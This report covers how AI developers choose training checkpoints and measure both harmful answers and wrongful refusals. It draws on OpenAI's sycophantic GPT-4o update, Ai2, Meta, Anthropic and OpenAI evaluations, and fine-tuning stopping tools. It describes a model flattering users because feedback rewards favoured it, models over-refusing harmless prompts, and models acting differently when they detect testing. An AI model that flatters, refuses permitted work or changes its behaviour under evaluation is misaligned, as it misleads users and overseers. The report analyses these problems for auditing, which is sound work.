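OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its reward signals, but an invented example shows how a small change could have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while user feedback gives the flattering answer 3 points more. If the main reward has a weight of 80% and feedback has 20%, the honest answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. If two changes each shift 4 percentage points of weight to feedback, either one alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.04 points, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.12 points.

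The offline tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just begun to reward the same kind of ratings, so the A/B test was only partly a held-out test. OpenAI doesn't draw this conclusion, but it does say that the A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

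Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It therefore had to weigh good scores against a few testers' unease, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

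The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In a passage of that statement quoted on its forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

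We can't tell whether OpenAI stopped training too late, because it published no scores from earlier in the run. If the combined reward favoured flattery from the start, an earlier checkpoint would have flattered users less only because it had learned less overall. Going back to the previous release worked because OpenAI had trained that model with different rewards.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a release even if the A/B test looks good and the evidence of a problem is a rough measurement or testers' opinions. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and publish known limitations with each update.

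The new rules don't specify how strong an objection has to be. Another developer could set a threshold before testing begins. For example, if two of ten testers independently report the same fault, the team would have to write a test for it and compare the new model with the current one before release.

### What open developers record

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes far more about how it chooses models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes training versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers divided their benchmarks into a development set, which guided decisions during the project, and an unseen set, which they kept for the end. The unseen set tested many of the same skills with different questions. For instance, they used the MATH benchmark during development and DeepMind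 Mathematics at the end.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers saved checkpoints at regular intervals and kept the one with the best development scores. Their published results also show that runs with a weak KL penalty could reach higher reward while scoring worse on the benchmarks overall. From this, outsiders can see what the researchers optimized, how they chose a checkpoint, and whether the gains carried over to new questions.

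Their procedure was weaker for safety. All six safety benchmarks were in the development set, so the unseen set couldn't show whether safety gains carried over. The main results also average the six into one score, although some include harmless prompts that the model should answer. This average can hide large differences between checkpoints. If harmful and harmless prompts count equally, a checkpoint that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 15% of harmless ones scores 90%, and so does one that refuses 85% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones.

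Ai2's later model, Olmo 3, shows that a released checkpoint may not be the best that a run can produce. Its developers chose a checkpoint that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning over others that did better on chat tests. They released the model in November 2025, then continued the reinforcement learning run of the largest reasoning version for about three more weeks. The result, Olmo 3.1, scored higher in mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. These scores don't show whether its refusals also improved.

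*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that, at each stage of post-training, Meta averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings. The released model was therefore not a checkpoint from any single run, and a curve from one of those runs wouldn't show how the averaged model behaves.

Meta weighed the rate of violations, where the model gives an unsafe answer, against the rate of false refusals, measuring both with its own prompts. Meta acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the results, and it doesn't name the competing models in its comparisons.

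The report also shows how filters change the trade-off between violations and false refusals. In English, filtering both prompts and answers with Llama Guard 3 cut violations by 86% but increased false refusals by 102%. Filtering only answers cut violations by 75% and increased false refusals by 25%. These are relative changes, so the absolute changes depend on the starting rates. For a model with 5% violations and 3% false refusals, filtering both would give 0.7% and 6.1%, while filtering only answers would give about 1.3% and 3.8%. A developer who needs fewer violations should therefore compare adding a filter with further training.

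### Refusal figures in recent system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic used its own prompts, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It tested the models without a system prompt through the API, the interface for software developers, and with a system prompt on its website, claude.ai.

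| Model | Harmless responses to harmful prompts, API | Harmless responses to harmful prompts, claude.ai | Harmless prompts refused, API | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (±0.73) | 99.53% (±0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (±0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (±0.16) | 98.54% (±0.14) | 0.09% (±0.02) | 0.47% (±0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (±0.15) | 99.20% (±0.07) | 0.59% (±0.05) | 1.54% (±0.10) |
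| Fable 5 | 96.94% (±0.21) | 99.54% (±0.07) | 0.01% (±0.01) | 0.59% (±0.08) |

The harmless response rate also counts answers that safely redirect the user, so it differs from H. Anthropic's grading marked 5.33% of Fable 5.1's answers on the API as harmful (100% minus the harmless response rate). Some of those answers may have done little damage. Anthropic says it grades strictly and that most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to give an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer.

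Adding the system prompt changed the results more than switching between these models did. For Fable 5.1, it cut the rate of harmful answers by 4.86 percentage points and raised B by 0.34 points. If 1% of requests were harmful and real requests resembled the test prompts, the system prompt would cause about seven wrongful refusals for each harmful answer it prevented. The Arabic fine-tuning run discussed earlier caused about 45 wrongful refusals for each additional correct refusal. The comparison is rough because the two studies count harm differently, but it suggests that developers should try changing the system prompt before changing the checkpoint.

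The table captions don't explain what the margins mean. If they are ordinary 95% intervals for independent answers, Fable 5.1's margin on the API corresponds to about 3,600 answers and Opus 5's to about 53,000. The real numbers may be quite different, especially if Anthropic adjusted for similarity between translations of the same prompt. An auditor should ask how many prompts Anthropic used and how it calculated the margins.

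Developers also need to report the sample size behind a result of 0%. If a model refuses none of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true B could still be about 0.3%. The choice of prompts matters even more. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of Anthropic's harmless prompts on the API, but it refused 11.5% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, according to Jordan's judge models. Anthropic's set is now too easy to help developers choose between checkpoints with a B close to zero.

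Single-prompt tests can also miss problems that appear in longer conversations. On the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single prompts about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% (±14) of longer conversations on the subject. The system prompt raised the score on longer conversations to 94% (±7). Mythos 5 scored 54% (±14) on them without a system prompt, so the margins are too wide to show which model is better. A developer would need many more conversations to choose between checkpoints with this test.

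These tests leave out the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, which also affect how often users get the answer they asked for. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. When they triggered, a weaker model answered instead. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to block fewer harmless requests. Developers can therefore change how cautious a product is by adjusting its safeguards, without choosing a new checkpoint.

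A new release may refuse fewer requests of both kinds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent without those extra safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model compared, and refused malicious requests least often. A developer with a strict floor on H for security requests might have rejected this model, while one more concerned about over-refusal might have preferred it.

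OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases its main safety tests on difficult examples from real use, including cases that earlier models handled badly. The score is the share of responses that comply with OpenAI's safety policies, in line with its use of safe completions. A chart plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra does better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the two combined. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

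Testing a new model on prompts that an old model failed makes almost any new model look better. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of requests, and half of their failures are on the same requests. On a test containing only the old model's failures, the old model will fail 100% of requests and the new model 50%. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor should ask how much of this gap remains on prompts chosen without reference to either model's failures.

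In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, half of the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI didn't use to generate training data, and the results include 95% confidence intervals. In a separate test, attackers hold conversations with the model and get several attempts, and the model passes only if it resists every one. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model facing 100 attempts would resist them all only 37% of the time.

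Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader can't work out the actual rates from these changes alone. For example, a fall of 3 percentage points in unjustified refusals could be from 4% to 1% or from 40% to 37%.

### Whether developers disclose a stopping rule

Neither Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card nor OpenAI's Astra card includes a stopping rule in its description of training. The refusal results in both cards compare finished models and don't show how H or B changed during a run. Anthropic says it saves "snapshots" at various points and that its results come from the final ones unless it specifies otherwise. The final snapshot could be the last one saved or the best of several. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the training summary of the card Anthropic published for those models in November.

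OpenAI discloses a related rule for Astra. A version of the model has to pass alignment tests before staff can use it internally. The card's overview doesn't include the passing scores or what the company does with a version that fails. OpenAI could train for longer, return to an earlier checkpoint or change the data, and each choice would affect over-refusal differently.

A developer may have a rule for choosing a checkpoint but keep it private, for commercial reasons or because details of the tests could help attackers. Outsiders then can't tell whether the developer set its limits before or after seeing the results.

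### What fine-tuning services offer

Developers who fine-tune a model through a commercial service may have access to automatic stopping, which Together AI offers for SFT and DPO. Its tool measures loss on the user's validation file, ends the run after a set number of tests without improvement, and returns the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In the company's example, the user planned 120 steps and allowed two tests without improvement. The loss was lowest at step 48 and didn't improve in the next two tests, so the run ended at step 72. The user received the checkpoint from step 48 and a refund for the 48 steps that weren't run.

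The tool avoids the common mistake of returning the last weights instead of the best ones. But it doesn't measure H or B, and a user's validation file may contain very few examples relevant to either. Suppose 5 of 500 validation examples are harmful prompts with refusals, and every example counts equally. If the average loss on those five rises by 1.0, the overall average rises by only 0.01. If the average loss on the other examples falls by 0.02 at the same time, the overall average still falls, and the tool records the new checkpoint as the best so far.

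Adding more safety examples to the file would make the loss more sensitive to them, but it would still depend on the wording of the reference answers. For safety fine-tuning, a user should turn off automatic stopping or set a high patience, then measure H and B on every checkpoint the service provides. If it provides only one, the user can run several short jobs of different lengths.

### Questions for an auditor

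An auditor can start with outside tests, which give every developer's model the same prompts. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques, and measures both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. But outside tests cover only released models, so an auditor needs information from the developer to judge whether it chose the right checkpoint.

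Published figures on models' awareness of being tested are hard to interpret. Anthropic looked for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let that affect a choice. It found strong signs in 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor could ask for the misbehaviour rate at several checkpoints, with and without those signs.

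The table lists the main questions and separates what developers have disclosed from what outsiders can only infer.

| Question for the developer | Disclosed so far | Left to inference |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoints did you compare, and what were H and B for each? | Ai2 explains how it chose among Tülu 3 checkpoints. Anthropic says that it saves snapshots. | Whether a closed model had a better checkpoint earlier in its run |
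| What limits did you set, and on what date? | OpenAI says that behaviour problems can block a release. | Where the limits are, and whether they came before the results |
| Which tests influenced training or the choice of checkpoint? | Ai2 separates development tests from unseen ones. OpenAI holds back some attackers from training. | Whether closed developers chose checkpoints using the tests they publish |
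| How many prompts did you use, and what do the margins mean? | Anthropic gives margins. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for its fixed jailbreak tests. | Whether small differences between models are real |
| Which system prompt and filters were active? | Anthropic and OpenAI test their models without production safeguards. Anthropic also reports results with a system prompt. | How often real users meet a wrongful refusal |
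| Did any tester object, and what did you do about it? | OpenAI describes the objections to the April 2025 update. | How often developers overrule their testers |
| What happened when you repeated the run? | Little for the largest models | Whether the recipe works reliably or one run was lucky |

The most useful single document would be a record of every saved checkpoint, with the number of prompts, the raw counts behind H and B, and the date of each test. An auditor could use this record and the dated plan to reapply the stopping rule and check whether it selects the released model. The auditor could then test that checkpoint and the next-best one on new prompts.
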